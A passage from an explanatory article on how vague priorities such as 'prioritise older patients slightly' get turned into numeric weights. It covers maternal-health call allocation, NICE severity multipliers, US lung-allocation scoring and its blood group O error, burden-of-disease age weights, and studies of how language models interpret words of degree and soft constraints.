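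The curves and the weighted sum could still describe the same person very differently. For one participant, the curves showed that the first dependent mattered far more than the second, and that years of life gained counted only when a patient had no dependents. The weighted sum showed neither pattern, although it was nearly as accurate for this person (76 percent against 78). When Cousins and colleagues simulated people who followed known rules, the curves recovered those rules well. The real participants' rules are unknown, so it is harder to tell whether the curves describe them correctly.

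Good predictions are weak evidence that a weight represents what a planner cares about. Suppose she regards everyone over 35 as equally "older". A weight on each year of age would correctly predict that she favours a woman of 45 over one of 20. But a solver using that weight would also rank a woman of 50 above one of 40, which the planner never intended.

### Goals for the whole population

A manager at ARMMAN who cannot name a weight can still look at a summary of recent calls and say that too many went to women who had other support. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* starts from instructions like this. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from examples of good decisions to a reward function that would produce them.

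The data cover ten weeks of calls in 2021 to a group of 2,127 women in Mumbai, at 71 calls a week. ARMMAN gives each woman a risk score from 0 to 3, with one point each for little education, a low income and not owning a phone. The instruction was to move calls from women with a score of 0 or 1 to women with 2 or 3. The method then has four steps:

1. A program goes back over the ten weeks and reassigns the calls as instructed. It chooses at random which women in each group lose or gain one, because the manager expressed no preference within the groups.
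2. It gives every woman a trial reward function and works out how likely the solver would be to call her each week.
3. It adjusts the rewards in small steps, so that the solver becomes more likely to make the reassigned calls.
4. It simulates the next ten weeks with the new rewards and shows the manager who would get calls and who would listen. She can accept the result or give another instruction.

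The researchers compared the learned rewards with rewards that a person might write by hand. The handwritten rewards gave low-risk women a value of 0.3 whether or not they were engaged, so calling them added no reward, and gave high-risk women 1 if engaged and 0 if not. In simulation, 388 of the 597 high-risk women had no chance of ever getting a call under the handwritten rewards, compared with seven under the learned rewards.

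Another instruction they tried, which comes close to "slightly", let the program move at most 30 calls a week from low-risk to high-risk women. In simulation, calls to high-risk women rose by 18 percent and their listening rose by 0.3 percent.

The manager can picture 30 calls more easily than a bonus of 0.06, but she still has to choose the number, and she can't tell from the learned rewards whether she chose well. Many reward functions lead to the same calls, just as every bonus above 0.15 does in the running example, so the rewards don't measure how much she values one group over another. She learns what others lose only from the simulation in the last step. The researchers had not yet used the method to allocate real calls.

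### Acting on a range of weights

If the planner's answers vary, or she regards some plans as on a par, the modeller may end up with a range of weights instead of a single one. Suppose her answers place the bonus for calling an older patient between 0 and 0.16. One way to choose a plan is the minimax regret rule. A plan's regret for a given bonus is the difference between its value and the value of the best plan for that bonus. The rule picks the plan whose largest regret across this range is smallest.

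For x calls moved, the calculation is as follows:

1. If the bonus is really 0, the best plan moves no calls. Moving x calls loses 0.15 on each, so the regret is 0.15x.
2. If the bonus is really 0.16, the best plan moves all 200 calls, at a net gain of 0.01 each. The regret is 0.01 × (200 − x).
3. For any fixed x, the regret is largest at one end of the range, so the modeller can ignore the values in between.
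4. The first regret grows with x and the second shrinks. They are equal when 0.16x = 2, so x is 12.5 and the largest regret is 1.875 units, or about three engaged patients.

Among whole numbers of calls, the best choice is 12, with a largest regret of 1.88 and an older share of 53 percent. If the modeller had used the midpoint of the range, 0.08, the solver would have kept the default.

Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier developed this approach for sequential decision problems in which the reward function is only partly known. They also use programs to put further questions to the decision-maker, chosen to reduce the largest regret. Phebe Vayanos and colleagues work on a related problem, with services for homeless people in mind. They ask a policymaker to make a small number of comparisons, chosen so that the policy they recommend is good even in the worst case consistent with the answers.

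In the running example, it would be enough to ask the planner one question, whether four more calls to older patients are worth giving up one engaged patient. If she firmly says yes, her bonus is at least 0.15 and moving every call leaves no regret, while after a firm no, the default leaves none. But if her bonus is close to 0.15, this is the question she would answer least reliably. The choice of questions also depends on the assumed formula. In simulations, *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) found that choosing each question based on earlier answers was more effective when the assumed formula was only slightly wrong.

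The table shows how much the result depends on the range, which a sceptic might call as arbitrary as a single number.

| Range for the bonus | Calls moved | Older share | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.14 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0 to 0.16 | 12.5 | 53.1% | 1.875 |
| 0 to 0.20 | 50 | 62.5% | 7.5 |
| 0.12 to 0.16 | 50 | 62.5% | 1.5 |
| 0.14 to 0.16 | 100 | 75% | 1 |

The sceptic is partly right, because raising the upper end from 0.16 to 0.20 quadruples the number of calls moved. But a single bonus is worse in this respect, as raising it from 0.14 to 0.16 moves all 200. The ends of a range are also easier to defend than a point inside it. If the planner consistently refuses to give up an engaged patient for three more calls to older patients, her bonus is below 0.20, and she doesn't have to say by how much.

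The last row of the table is more troubling because the rule gives older patients 75 percent of the calls even though the planner's weight is now known almost exactly. A bonus near 0.15 makes all 201 Pareto-optimal allocations almost equally good, so the rule picks one halfway between the extremes and the programme loses 15 units of benefit, which is more than a marginal loss. The rule uses only the bonus, so a planner who also wants a small change has to state that separately. With a utility budget of 1 percent, for instance, the solver would stop after nine moves.

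### Letting a language model choose

A planner might prefer to describe what she wants and let a language model find the allocation that fits. Jovine, Ye and colleagues tried this in *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) with flights, headphones and university exam timetables. For each task, an experienced person wrote down their priorities and then ranked by hand the best 11 to 16 of up to 4,938 options.

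In one version of the method, the language model turns the written priorities into weights, criticises the option that ranks highest under them, and then revises the weights. The other version uses no weights. The model picks a winner from each of several random batches of options, then an overall winner from those.

To predict when weights would work, the researchers drew 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the top option was one the expert had ranked. The share was 34 percent for one flight search but 0.15 percent for the exam timetables. On the headphones task, removing strict requirements such as a maximum price raised the share from 5.5 to 24.4 percent. The weighted version then chose much better headphones, while the batch version did about equally well with or without those requirements.

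In the running example, this figure would be zero for a planner who wants an older share between 51 and 60 percent, because every set of weights leads to 50 percent, 100 percent or a tie. The model would not settle on the allocation she wanted, however often it revised its weights. The batch version could choose 55 percent directly.

The experiments are small, with one expert for each task and two language models that newer ones have since surpassed. For comparison, four other people read each expert's written priorities and searched the same options, and many of their first choices were not on the expert's list. Jovine and colleagues found that their method chose a listed option more consistently than these readers did, although the readers' best choices were very good. Since people can read a full description of someone's priorities and still choose options that person did not list, a planner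 who writes only one sentence should check the allocation herself. The batch version also gives her no weight to inspect, and because the batches are random, the same sentence may lead to a different allocation on another run.

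## Priorities that public bodies have turned into numbers

Public bodies have faced the planner's problem with medicines, donor lungs and disease statistics. They had to publish a figure for the size of the priority and apply it to everyone, so they couldn't settle it in conversation with one manager.

### A multiplier for severe illness

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in a health state that people value half as highly counts as 0.5. A committee divides a treatment's extra cost by the QALYs it adds and compares the result with a threshold. The standard threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY until April 2026, when it rose to £25,000 to £35,000.

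Since January 2022, committees have multiplied the QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 if the condition is severe enough. NICE DSU's *Severity Weights in NICE Technology Appraisals* defines severity as the future health that people lose under current care, compared with the general population of the same age and sex. Committees measure the loss in two ways:

absolute shortfall = QALYs expected without the condition − QALYs expected with it

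proportional shortfall = absolute shortfall / QALYs expected without the condition

Later years count for slightly less in both measures. The table gives the cut-offs. The Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organisation, also describes them in *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*. If the two measures give different weights, the higher weight applies.

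| Multiplier | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 85% | Below 12 QALYs |
| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 QALYs |
| 1.7 | 95% or more | 18 QALYs or more |

Suppose a woman of 40 could expect 20 more QALYs without her condition and 5 with it. She loses 15, which qualifies for a weight of 1.2, although her proportional shortfall is only 75 percent. A woman of 80 might expect 5 QALYs without her condition and 0.5 with it. Her absolute shortfall cannot reach 12, but she loses 90 percent of her remaining QALYs, so she also qualifies for 1.2. She would qualify for 1.7 only if she had no more than 0.25 QALYs left, or about three months in full health.

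A treatment that costs an extra £20,000 and adds 0.5 QALYs costs £40,000 per QALY, which is above the threshold. A multiplier of 1.2 lowers the figure to about £33,300, inside the range where committees use their judgement, and a multiplier of 1.7 lowers it to about £23,500. A treatment costing £20,000 per QALY would pass without a multiplier, and one costing £70,000 per QALY would fail even with a multiplier of 1.7.

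The severity multiplier replaced an end-of-life rule from 2009. That rule favoured treatments that extended life by at least three months for people with less than two years to live, and its maximum weight was also 1.7. It gave no extra weight to treatments for people who faced decades of serious disability.

NICE wanted the new weights to widen the priority without raising total spending or displacing more care for other patients than the old rule did. A minister called this principle "opportunity cost neutrality" in an answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Medical Treatments* page.

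Neutrality limits the total extra weight but allows many ways of distributing it. Suppose the old rule had applied a weight of 1.7 to 20 percent of all the QALYs under assessment, so that the average weight was 1.14 (the shares are invented). NICE could keep that average by giving 1.7 to 10 percent of QALYs and 1.2 to 35 percent. It could also give 1.7 to 16 percent and 1.2 to 14 percent, or drop the upper level and give 1.4 to 35 percent. NICE has to choose among these on other grounds. It used data from earlier appraisals to set the weights and cut-offs, but OHE complains that NICE has explained little about how it arrived at them.

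NICE's board reviewed the multiplier in September 2024, concluded that it was working as intended and left the weights unchanged. NICE reported that a higher proportion of decisions on cancer treatments had been positive than under the end-of-life rule. It also compared a group of decisions with the old rule, and in a third of them (7) the new weight of 1.7 equalled the old maximum. The ABPI, the drug industry's trade body, objects in *UK missing opportunity to unlock medicines for severe conditions* that some treatments now get less weight than they would have under the end-of-life rule. That is almost unavoidable if a fixed total weight has to cover more conditions. But widening the rule hadn't yet moved much weight away from cancer. In a sample that the consultancy LCP (2024) analysed, 13 of the 14 uses of the multiplier were for cancer.

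After a later public dialogue on severe disease, NICE published a recommendation to study whether the weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.7 match people's values or whether others would fit better. The weights are still in use in late 2026. *A guide to calculating burden of illness for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024), which explains how to calculate shortfall, was updated that September.

Their effect has changed, though, because the upper threshold has risen. A treatment with a multiplier of 1.7 could previously cost up to £51,000 per unweighted QALY and still meet the threshold, and now it can cost up to £59,500. NICE also plans to introduce new survey values for health states, which would alter the shortfalls, but its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* predicts that most treatments would keep the same severity weight.

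### Points for donor lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for donor organs in the United States. Until March 2023, it sorted lung candidates into 36 classes and ranked them only within each class. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), a paper for the OPTN's board, explains that a much sicker patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could not move ahead of one at 249.

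The composite allocation score replaced the classes with a weighted sum. Each candidate gets a rating from 0 to 100 on each attribute, the computer multiplies each rating by the attribute's weight, and the results add up to a score out of 100. Urgency has a weight of 25 percent, so a candidate rated 75.608 for urgency gets 18.902 points for it.

The ratings contain value judgements too. Each day a candidate is likely to survive after a transplant adds the same number of points. On the waiting list, a day counts for more when a candidate has few left. The committee reasoned that losing one day removes a quarter of the remaining chance from somebody with four days, but only a hundredth from somebody with 100. Candidates who joined the list before turning 18 get all the points for children, and everyone else gets none.

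The score that took effect in 2023 gave children 20 points. Urgency was worth up to 25 points, so an adult who was otherwise identical to a child needed an urgency rating more than 80 points higher, on a 100-point scale, to rank above the child. The table shows how the weights developed, in percentages. Some totals differ from 100 because of rounding.

| Attribute | Old rules for adult donors, estimated | Community exercise | Committee's final exercise | Score from March 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
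|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency on the waiting list | 7 | 18 | 29 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19 | 13 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biology that makes matching hard | 5 | 18 | 17 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Age (under 18) | 4, in favour of adults | 22 | 31 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Earlier living donors | None | 11 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Distance and ease of placement | 81 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

The first column comes from an analysis that worked backwards from past rankings to the weights that would best reproduce them. Distance has a weight of 81 percent when the comparison is between a candidate at the donor's hospital and one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over more ordinary distances its weight was far lower, although still the largest. As with the price of cars, the weight depends on the range being compared.

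### Pairwise comparisons and optimisation

For the second column, the OPTN invited patients, professionals and the public to take part in an analytic hierarchy process, a method that the mathematician Thomas Saaty devised for turning comparisons into weights. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 196 people took part and typically spent eight minutes on it. They compared attributes two at a time on a scale from 1, for equal importance, to 9, for an extreme difference. The standard calculation for one person and three attributes is as follows:

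1. Suppose she rates urgency as 2 times as important as survival after transplant and 6 times as important as ease of placement. She also rates survival as 5 times as important as ease of placement.
2. Her first two answers imply 3 for the last comparison, so her answers are inconsistent and no set of weights fits all of them.
3. For each attribute, multiply its ratios to all three attributes (the ratio to itself is 1) and take the cube root. For urgency this is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 6, or 2.29. Survival gets 1.36 and ease of placement 0.32.
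4. Divide each result by their sum. The weights are 58, 34 and 8 percent.

The calculation hides the contradiction, so a neat set of percentages doesn't mean that she had a settled view. The groups also disagreed. Staff who recover organs ranked past living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. The general public gave survival after transplant almost twice the weight of urgency, the reverse of the existing policy. Alcorn reminded the committee that the exercise was not a public opinion survey.

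The lung committee also did the exercise, and its first answers gave children 26 percent of the weight. It then met to discuss the rates of exchange between attributes that the weights implied, and repeated the exercise (OPTN, 2020). In the final results, children had 31 percent (OPTN, 2021).

None of these answers showed what would happen to patients, so the OPTN commissioned simulations. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used the simulation data to estimate how far each outcome could improve and how much the others would worsen as a result. Its method resembled the one that Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis had developed for kidney points. One of the team's curves showed that raising the weight on priority for children above 30 percent brought them no further benefit. The committee used such curves to narrow the options, and all six scenarios in the next round of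 simulations set that weight at 20 percent. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (2024) reports that the committee finally chose weights that the team's analysis had highlighted.

Five results from Miller and Alcorn's paper show the choice it faced:

| Simulated policy | Deaths on the waiting list | Died within two years of transplant | Median distance, nautical miles |
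|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 435 | 23.4% | 195 |
| Urgency and survival equal, placement 10% (chosen) | 260 | 23.4% | 353 |
| The same, placement 15% | 269 | 23.6% | 283 |
| The same, placement 20% | 280 | 24.1% | 236 |
| Urgency twice survival, placement 10% | 231 | 23.7% | 345 |

In the simulation, doubling the weight on urgency relative to survival prevented 29 more deaths on the waiting list but led to slightly more deaths after transplant. The table showed the committee this trade-off in numbers of people, though the reliability of those numbers depended on the simulation, and the committee still had to make an ethical choice.

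### The error that affected blood group O

Patients with blood group O can accept lungs only from group O donors, but patients in other groups can accept those lungs too. The old rules generally offered lungs first to candidates with the donor's own blood group, which kept many group O lungs for group O patients. The new score had no such rule. It gave patients points according to how hard it was to find them a compatible donor, but group O patients got too few points to make up for the extra competition.

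The first monitoring report, after three months, showed an unexpected fall in group O patients' share of transplants. UNOS, the contractor that ran the network, acknowledged that this was inconsistent with the simulations. In July 2023 the network traced the discrepancy to the simulations' failure to screen out incompatible blood groups, according to *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network. The same simulations also produced the figures for deaths and distances, so those deserve some doubt too.

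OPTN (2023) reported that lung transplants rose from 1,387 in the six months before the new lung policy to 1,543 in the six months after. HRSA's *Lung Transplants Continue to Increase Six Months Post-Implementation of New Lung Policy* reported that transplants for blood group O patients fell from 646 to 601. Their share of the total fell from about 47 to 39 percent, even though the overall figures looked like a success.

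After a two-week comment period, the board approved a correction on 22 September 2023, which took effect five days later. The correction kept the weight for blood group at 5 percent but changed the rating scale to give group O patients more of the available points. HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* reports that their transplants had risen by 11.6 percent three months later. Some transplant surgeons thought the network had told the public too little. ArcaMax, a news syndicator, reported that they called the episode "deeply troubling" in a letter and that the number of patients affected was in dispute.

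### Later results and the 2026 weights

The transplant rate rose from 291 to 321 per 100 patient-years in the first six months, although the simulations had predicted a fall. A review of later studies, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), finds higher transplant rates and fewer deaths on the waiting list. Before-and-after comparisons like these can't separate the score's effect from other changes, such as a larger supply of donor lungs.

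The score also made lungs travel further, and it coincided with a rise in out-of-sequence allocation, where staff skip people on the list and give the lungs to someone lower down. In October 2025 the board asked the lung committee for changes that would reduce this. The committee had little time for modelling, but it found that deaths on the waiting list rose if placement got more than 15 percent. All its members were uncomfortable with changing the score at all, partly because skipping had already fallen almost to its earlier level. They advised that 15 percent was the most responsible figure if the board insisted on acting. The board adopted it on 20 November 2025 by 30 votes to 2, according to OPTN (2025).

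To make room for the extra five points, the board multiplied every other weight by 85/90. Children's points fell from 20 to 18.89 and the points for urgency from 25 to 23.61, so the ratio between them stayed the same. Placement gained relative to everything else. For example, its full range rose from 40 percent of the full range for urgency to 64 percent. The board also replaced the distance scale, so the change in weight doesn't show the full effect.

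The new weights took effect in May 2026 as an emergency measure and expire after a year unless the board adopts or replaces them. HRSA (2026) invited comments until 3 July. In comments on HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, two directors of a transplant programme in Florida argue that older patients with scarred lungs already lose points for expected survival and would now lose more because they often need lungs from far away. Another commenter points out that the change has cut the group O points that the 2023 correction raised, and that nobody has published a model of all the blood-group changes together.

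Kidney allocation was meant to follow. In October 2023 the kidney committee was adjusting weights with the MIT team, looking at children, travel distance and patients whose antibodies rule out most donors. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) includes a set of optimised weights. Transplant professionals commenting on OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) asked whether small differences in score are meaningful. This is a fair question, because the system calculates lung scores to four decimal places.

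HRSA then stopped the work. In *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*, Lynch (2025) attributes this mainly to a shortage of money and more urgent safety work. Before the network can resume, he wants a plan for dealing with skipped lung patients and another for monitoring the next organ whose allocation changes. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) confirms that the pause will last until the problem of skipped patients is resolved. Work on kidneys does not seem to have restarted, so kidney allocation still relies on classes.

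### Age weights in the burden of disease

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health the world loses to each disease and injury. It measures this loss in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), the sum of years lost to early death and years lived with disability. *Disability weights, discounting and age weighting of DALYs*, a World Health Organization page, stresses the measure's egalitarian principles. The study took account of age and sex but ignored income, race, occupation and all other personal characteristics.

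Age did affect the value of a year, however. In the original study, which covered 1990, a year of healthy life at age x had the weight

0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x).

The weight peaks at age 25, where it is 0.1658 × 25 × 0.368 = 1.52. At 70 it is 0.1658 × 70 × 0.061 = 0.71, so a year lost at 25 counted slightly more than twice as much as one lost at 70. Weights were above 1 from about age 9 to 55 and below 1 for younger children and older adults.

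Christopher Murray, who designed the measure, justified the curve by people's social roles, since young and middle-aged adults look after children and the old. The constant 0.04 set the age with the greatest weight, and 0.1658 kept the total global burden about the same as it would have been without age weights. Another constant let analysts switch the weights off or apply them in part.

The curve lowered the value of years in childhood, but a baby's death counted for slightly more than it would have without the weights, because the baby also lost the heavily weighted years of adulthood. Over a life of 80 years, the weights add up to about 86. A death at 70 that cost someone ten years of life counted as only 6.2. These figures leave out the study's separate discount of 3 percent a year for future health, which had a far larger effect on infant deaths and cut the 86 years to 33.

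Critics objected that a year of life is worth the same to the person who lives it at any age. They also asked why the study didn't weight people by occupation, if caring for others justified extra weight. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which leads the study, consulted philosophers, ethicists and economists. According to IHME, the 2010 edition dropped both the age weights and the discount.

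### What the figures depended on

NICE first fixed the average weight, and Murray first fixed the global burden. This kept the priority from inflating the overall figure, but it did not determine how much a severely ill patient or a 25-year-old should count relative to someone else. Murray justified his relative weights with an argument about social roles. NICE chose weights that fitted its past decisions and is only now asking whether the public agrees with them.

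The lung committee first asked people about their priorities, used the answers to help choose what to simulate, and set the final weights after seeing the simulated outcomes. Children received a weight of 20 percent, close to the community's 22 but well below the committee's own 31. Survival after transplant received more weight than either exercise had given it.

The error over group O came from the rating scale and from a simulation that couldn't test that scale. A better survey would not have prevented the error, because the participants had already said that hard-to-match patients deserved priority and the committee had given them a weight. Monitoring found the error within months because somebody had decided in advance to count transplants by blood group. A similar loss to a group that nobody counted would probably have gone unnoticed. Anyone could see the disputed judgement in the age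 weights by reading the formula, without such monitoring, yet the weights lasted for nearly two decades.

Dropping the age weights was also easier to correct for afterwards. The 2010 edition recalculated the 1990 figures without them, so readers could compare the two years on the same basis. The lung network could change the points for the next group O patient, but it couldn't take back lungs it had already allocated.

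## How language models turn words of degree into numbers

NICE and the lung committee spent years setting their weights. A planner who types "prioritise older patients slightly" into a language model gets a number, or code that contains one, within seconds. Unless she checks the result herself, she can rely on that number only if "slightly" means a fairly settled amount and the model reproduces that amount.

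### How people read words of degree

Psychologists have tried for decades to measure how people interpret such words. Hersh and Caramazza describe early work by Mosier, who found that adding "very" or "extremely" to an adjective moved its meaning further from neutral. Cliff (1959), in *Adverbs as Multipliers*, proposed that the adverb multiplies the adjective's distance from neutral by a fixed factor, about 0.5 for "slightly" and 1.5 for "extremely". If people rate "pleasant" at 2 points above neutral, they should rate "slightly pleasant" at about 1.

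A factor of a half would help the modeller only if she knew how strong "prioritise" is on its own. If the planner used "prioritise" for a ten-point rise in the older share, "slightly prioritise" would mean five points. If "prioritise" meant a bonus of 0.40, "slightly prioritise" would mean 0.20, and older patients in the running example would get all 400 calls with either bonus. If "prioritise" meant 0.25, "slightly prioritise" would mean 0.125, and the solver would keep the default.

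The formula is in doubt. *Testing the multiplicative hypothesis of intensifiers* (Wright, Gaskell and O'Muircheartaigh, 1995) found that it did not fit when the same people responded to several intensifiers. The paper also cites earlier research in which different people saw different intensifiers and the choice of word often had little effect.

People agree more about the order of these words than about the number each one stands for. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) cites a 1990 compilation by Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz in which the typical numbers for probability words kept a clear order but individual values varied widely. In *Quantifying the qualities of language*, Hancock and Volante also found large differences between people in the numbers they attached to probability words and rating-scale labels. A language model trained on human writing therefore has no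 single number to learn for "slightly".

### Ten words and one allocation

Tabach tested ten words of degree on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2025. In an invented workplace, staff divide their time between three tasks, and the shares must add up to 100 percent. The model received an instruction such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had to set the new share through a software tool. Only the word of degree changed between instructions. Tabach tested each word 30 times, always in a fresh session.

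"Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced a share of 50 percent in every run. The typical share for "moderately" was lower, at 45 percent. Tabach suggests that the word may have worked as advice to keep things moderate. The five stronger words gave 60, 65 or 70 percent, with "drastically" and "dramatically" at the top. The model's shares roughly followed the strength of the words but did not reflect the finer distinctions.

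These instructions did not give the current share, so the model had no baseline for "slightly more". It may also return 50 percent for any request for an increase. A request without an adverb would have settled this, but Tabach did not try one.

In most of the experiment, the instruction stated the starting share, which ranged from 0 to 89 percent. Tabach ranked the answers and measured how much of the variation in rank was associated with the starting share (0.782) and how much with the word (0.079). These figures come from separate tests, so they are not parts of one total.

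These two figures can't show that the words have no stable numeric meaning, although Tabach takes the gap as evidence of that. Suppose each word always added its own fixed amount to the share, from 1 point for the weakest word to 10 for the strongest. Each word's meaning would then be stable, but the starting share would still account for 99 percent of the variance in the final share because the starting shares were so far apart.

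The size of the changes is better evidence. From a starting share of 0 or 5 percent, the stronger words led to shares about 40 points higher than the weaker words did. The gap was only 5 points from 50 percent, and there was none from 75 percent, where all ten words typically led to 80 percent. Some narrowing makes sense because higher starting shares leave less room for an increase, but 50 percent still leaves plenty. The phone programme's default also gives older patients 50 percent, so if a model treated calls as this one treated architects' time, replacing a weak word with a strong one would move only about 20 more of the 400 calls.

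At 89 percent, the model sometimes made no change. "Slightly" and the other four weaker words always produced a small increase. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" never produced one, and "dramatically" produced one in only 1 of 30 runs. When there was no increase, the output was a written reply, usually about the shares having to add up to 100 percent. "Drastically" led to an increase in 28 of 30 runs, typically to 91.2 percent. A request for "considerably" more would therefore have produced a smaller share than a request for "slightly" more, and replacing "drastically" with "dramatically" would usually have prevented the increase.

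Tabach ran the whole experiment twice, for 6,620 runs in all, changing how much randomness the model adds to its answers. With randomness at its minimum, 24 percent of the combinations of word and starting share gave more than one answer over 30 runs. At the higher setting, 69 percent did, although the broad pattern stayed the same. When asked for an exact percentage, the model always returned it, so the variation came from interpreting the words, not from using the tool.

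The study is a preprint by a single author, on one small model and one invented task, and it covers only increases. Tabach chose the expected order of the ten words himself, and only three of them appear in the linguists' lists he based it on. Most importantly, he did not give the same prompts to people. Many English speakers would treat "slightly" and "marginally" as synonyms, so giving them the same number may not be a mistake. Tabach plans to survey people and to repeat the test on other companies' models. Until then, the exact percentages are known only for Claude Haiku 4.5 and may not hold for larger models.

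The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. *VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025) asked 203 people how accurately statements such as "There are a lot of apples in the image" described photographs of 2 to 100 objects. Ratings of "many" rose with the number of objects, and ratings of "a few" fell. The study then asked five older models about the quantity of objects in each picture and measured how likely each model was to reply with these statements. Two models roughly followed the human pattern, but the resemblance disappeared when the question asked for a description of the image instead. Other ways of testing the models also gave inconsistent results. A modeller who asks a language model whether 55 percent counts as "slightly more" than 50 may therefore get an answer that doesn't match the share the model would choose itself.

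### Separating "must" from "prefer"

Tabach's model had to supply one number for a task that was already set up. If a planner describes her whole problem in words, the language model must also write the optimisation problem and work out which of her statements are requirements and which are wishes. Researchers call this autoformulation. In *ASTOR*, Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026) argue that earlier work concentrated on hard constraints. They offer a method for handling soft ones and a set of test problems called SoftOR.

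ASTOR works in three steps:

1. The language model receives the problem together with a formal grammar, a set of rules for writing down optimisation problems. The grammar has one kind of entry for hard constraints and another for soft ones. Each soft constraint must carry either a penalty weight or a priority level.
2. The model writes the problem as a structured list of such entries. It has to decide from the wording where each statement belongs.
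3. An ordinary program checks the list and translates it into code for a solver, without any further help from the language model.

The grammar therefore forces a choice between "must" and "prefer", but it can't make that choice correct. For the travel problems in SoftOR, Goel and her colleagues fixed the right answers with a list of cue words:

| Wording | Treatment in SoftOR |
|---|---|
| "must", "need", "cannot", "non-negotiable" | Hard constraint |
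| "should", "important", "plan to" | Strong preference |
| "prefer", "would like", "hope", "ideally" | Weak preference |

The list follows linguists' work on words for obligation, intention and desire. People don't always use these words that way. For example, a polite manager may say "I would like" about something she considers compulsory. On these problems, ASTOR treated 17 of 124 preferences as hard constraints and 5 of 116 hard constraints as preferences. Most of these errors didn't harm the final plan.

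The same words can lead to different decisions depending on whether they become weights or priority levels. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a ward manager wants to keep down the hours of a nurse, Alice, who must work at least two eight-hour shifts. She strongly prefers to work Monday and Tuesday, and slightly prefers to work Thursday. If the penalty is 3 for each strong preference not met and 1 for the slight one, Alice works only Monday and Tuesday, because a Thursday shift would add eight hours to avoid a penalty of 1. Under a strict ordering that puts preferences above hours, she works all three days. "Slightly" then means only that Thursday ranks below the other two days, and even the weakest preference outweighs any number of hours.

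ASTOR solved 88.5 percent of the 355 problems in SoftOR. The next best method, in which several language-model agents work together, solved 84.8 percent, a difference of 13 problems. A language model that answered without a solver solved 52.7 percent. ASTOR's lead depends on the language model it uses. On a sample of 45 problems with a weaker model, ASTOR solved 27 percent, while the same model solved 44 percent when simply asked to write solver code. With a stronger model, both methods solved 80 percent.

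The headline figure is weak evidence of how well a method sets the sizes of weights, because 340 of the 355 problems use a strict ordering. To solve those, a method has to rank the preferences but not work out how much more one matters than another. Only the 15 nurse-scheduling problems require weights.

### Why an order is easier to recover than a ratio

Language expresses order directly. Anyone who reads "slightly prefers", "prefers" and "strongly prefers" can put them in order, but nothing in the phrases says whether a strong preference counts for three slight ones or nine. Suppose that a ward has to choose between three rosters, each of which refuses some of the nurses' requests:

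| Roster | Requests refused | Penalty with weights 1, 2, 3 | Penalty with weights 1, 5, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One strong | 3 | 9 |
| B | Two ordinary | 4 | 10 |
| C | Four slight | 4 | 4 |

Both sets of weights keep the order, but the solver picks roster A with the first set and roster C with the second. Either one nurse loses something she strongly wanted or four colleagues each lose something they slightly wanted.

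Sometimes the order is enough. Let n₁, n₂ and n₃ be the numbers of slight, ordinary and strong requests that a roster refuses, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ their weights. The total penalty w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ can also be written as

w₁(n₁ + n₂ + n₃) + (w₂ − w₁)(n₂ + n₃) + (w₃ − w₂)n₃.

If the weights are positive and increase from w₁ to w₃, the three factors w₁, w₂ − w₁ and w₃ − w₂ are all positive. One roster is therefore at least as good as another under every such set of weights if it refuses no more requests in total, no more ordinary and strong requests combined, and no more strong requests. Roster A refuses fewer requests than roster C in total but more strong ones, so the choice between them depends on the sizes of the weights.

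When preferences compete with something else, such as hours, the penalties need the right size as well as the right ratio. If we multiply Alice's penalties by ten, to 30 and 10, a strong preference still counts as much as three slight ones. But refusing Thursday now adds 10 points and granting it adds only eight hours, so she works all three days.

The phone programme has the same problem in a simpler form, because the planner has only one priority to weigh against task utility. With no second priority to rank it against, the modeller knows only that the bonus is above zero. Whether the bonus moves any calls in the running example depends on the 0.15 threshold, which comes from the patients' gains, not from the planner's sentence. A language model could find the threshold only by working through those gains, or by trying a bonus and revising it after seeing the simulated calls.

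### Nurse schedules with the weights hidden and shown

The nurse-scheduling problems show how much it can matter when priorities are given without numbers. They come from a published collection in which every request has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, and the penalty is 100 points for each missing nurse on a shift and 1 point for each surplus nurse. Goel and colleagues replaced these numbers with words. A weight of 1 became "slightly prefers", 2 became "prefers" and 3 became "strongly prefers", while understaffing became "far more serious" than overstaffing. Each method had to derive weights from the wording, and the researchers scored the finished rosters with the original weights. They then repeated the test with the original weights supplied.

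| Method | Best possible roster, weights hidden | Best possible roster, weights shown |
|---|---|---|
| Language model writes solver code | 9 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
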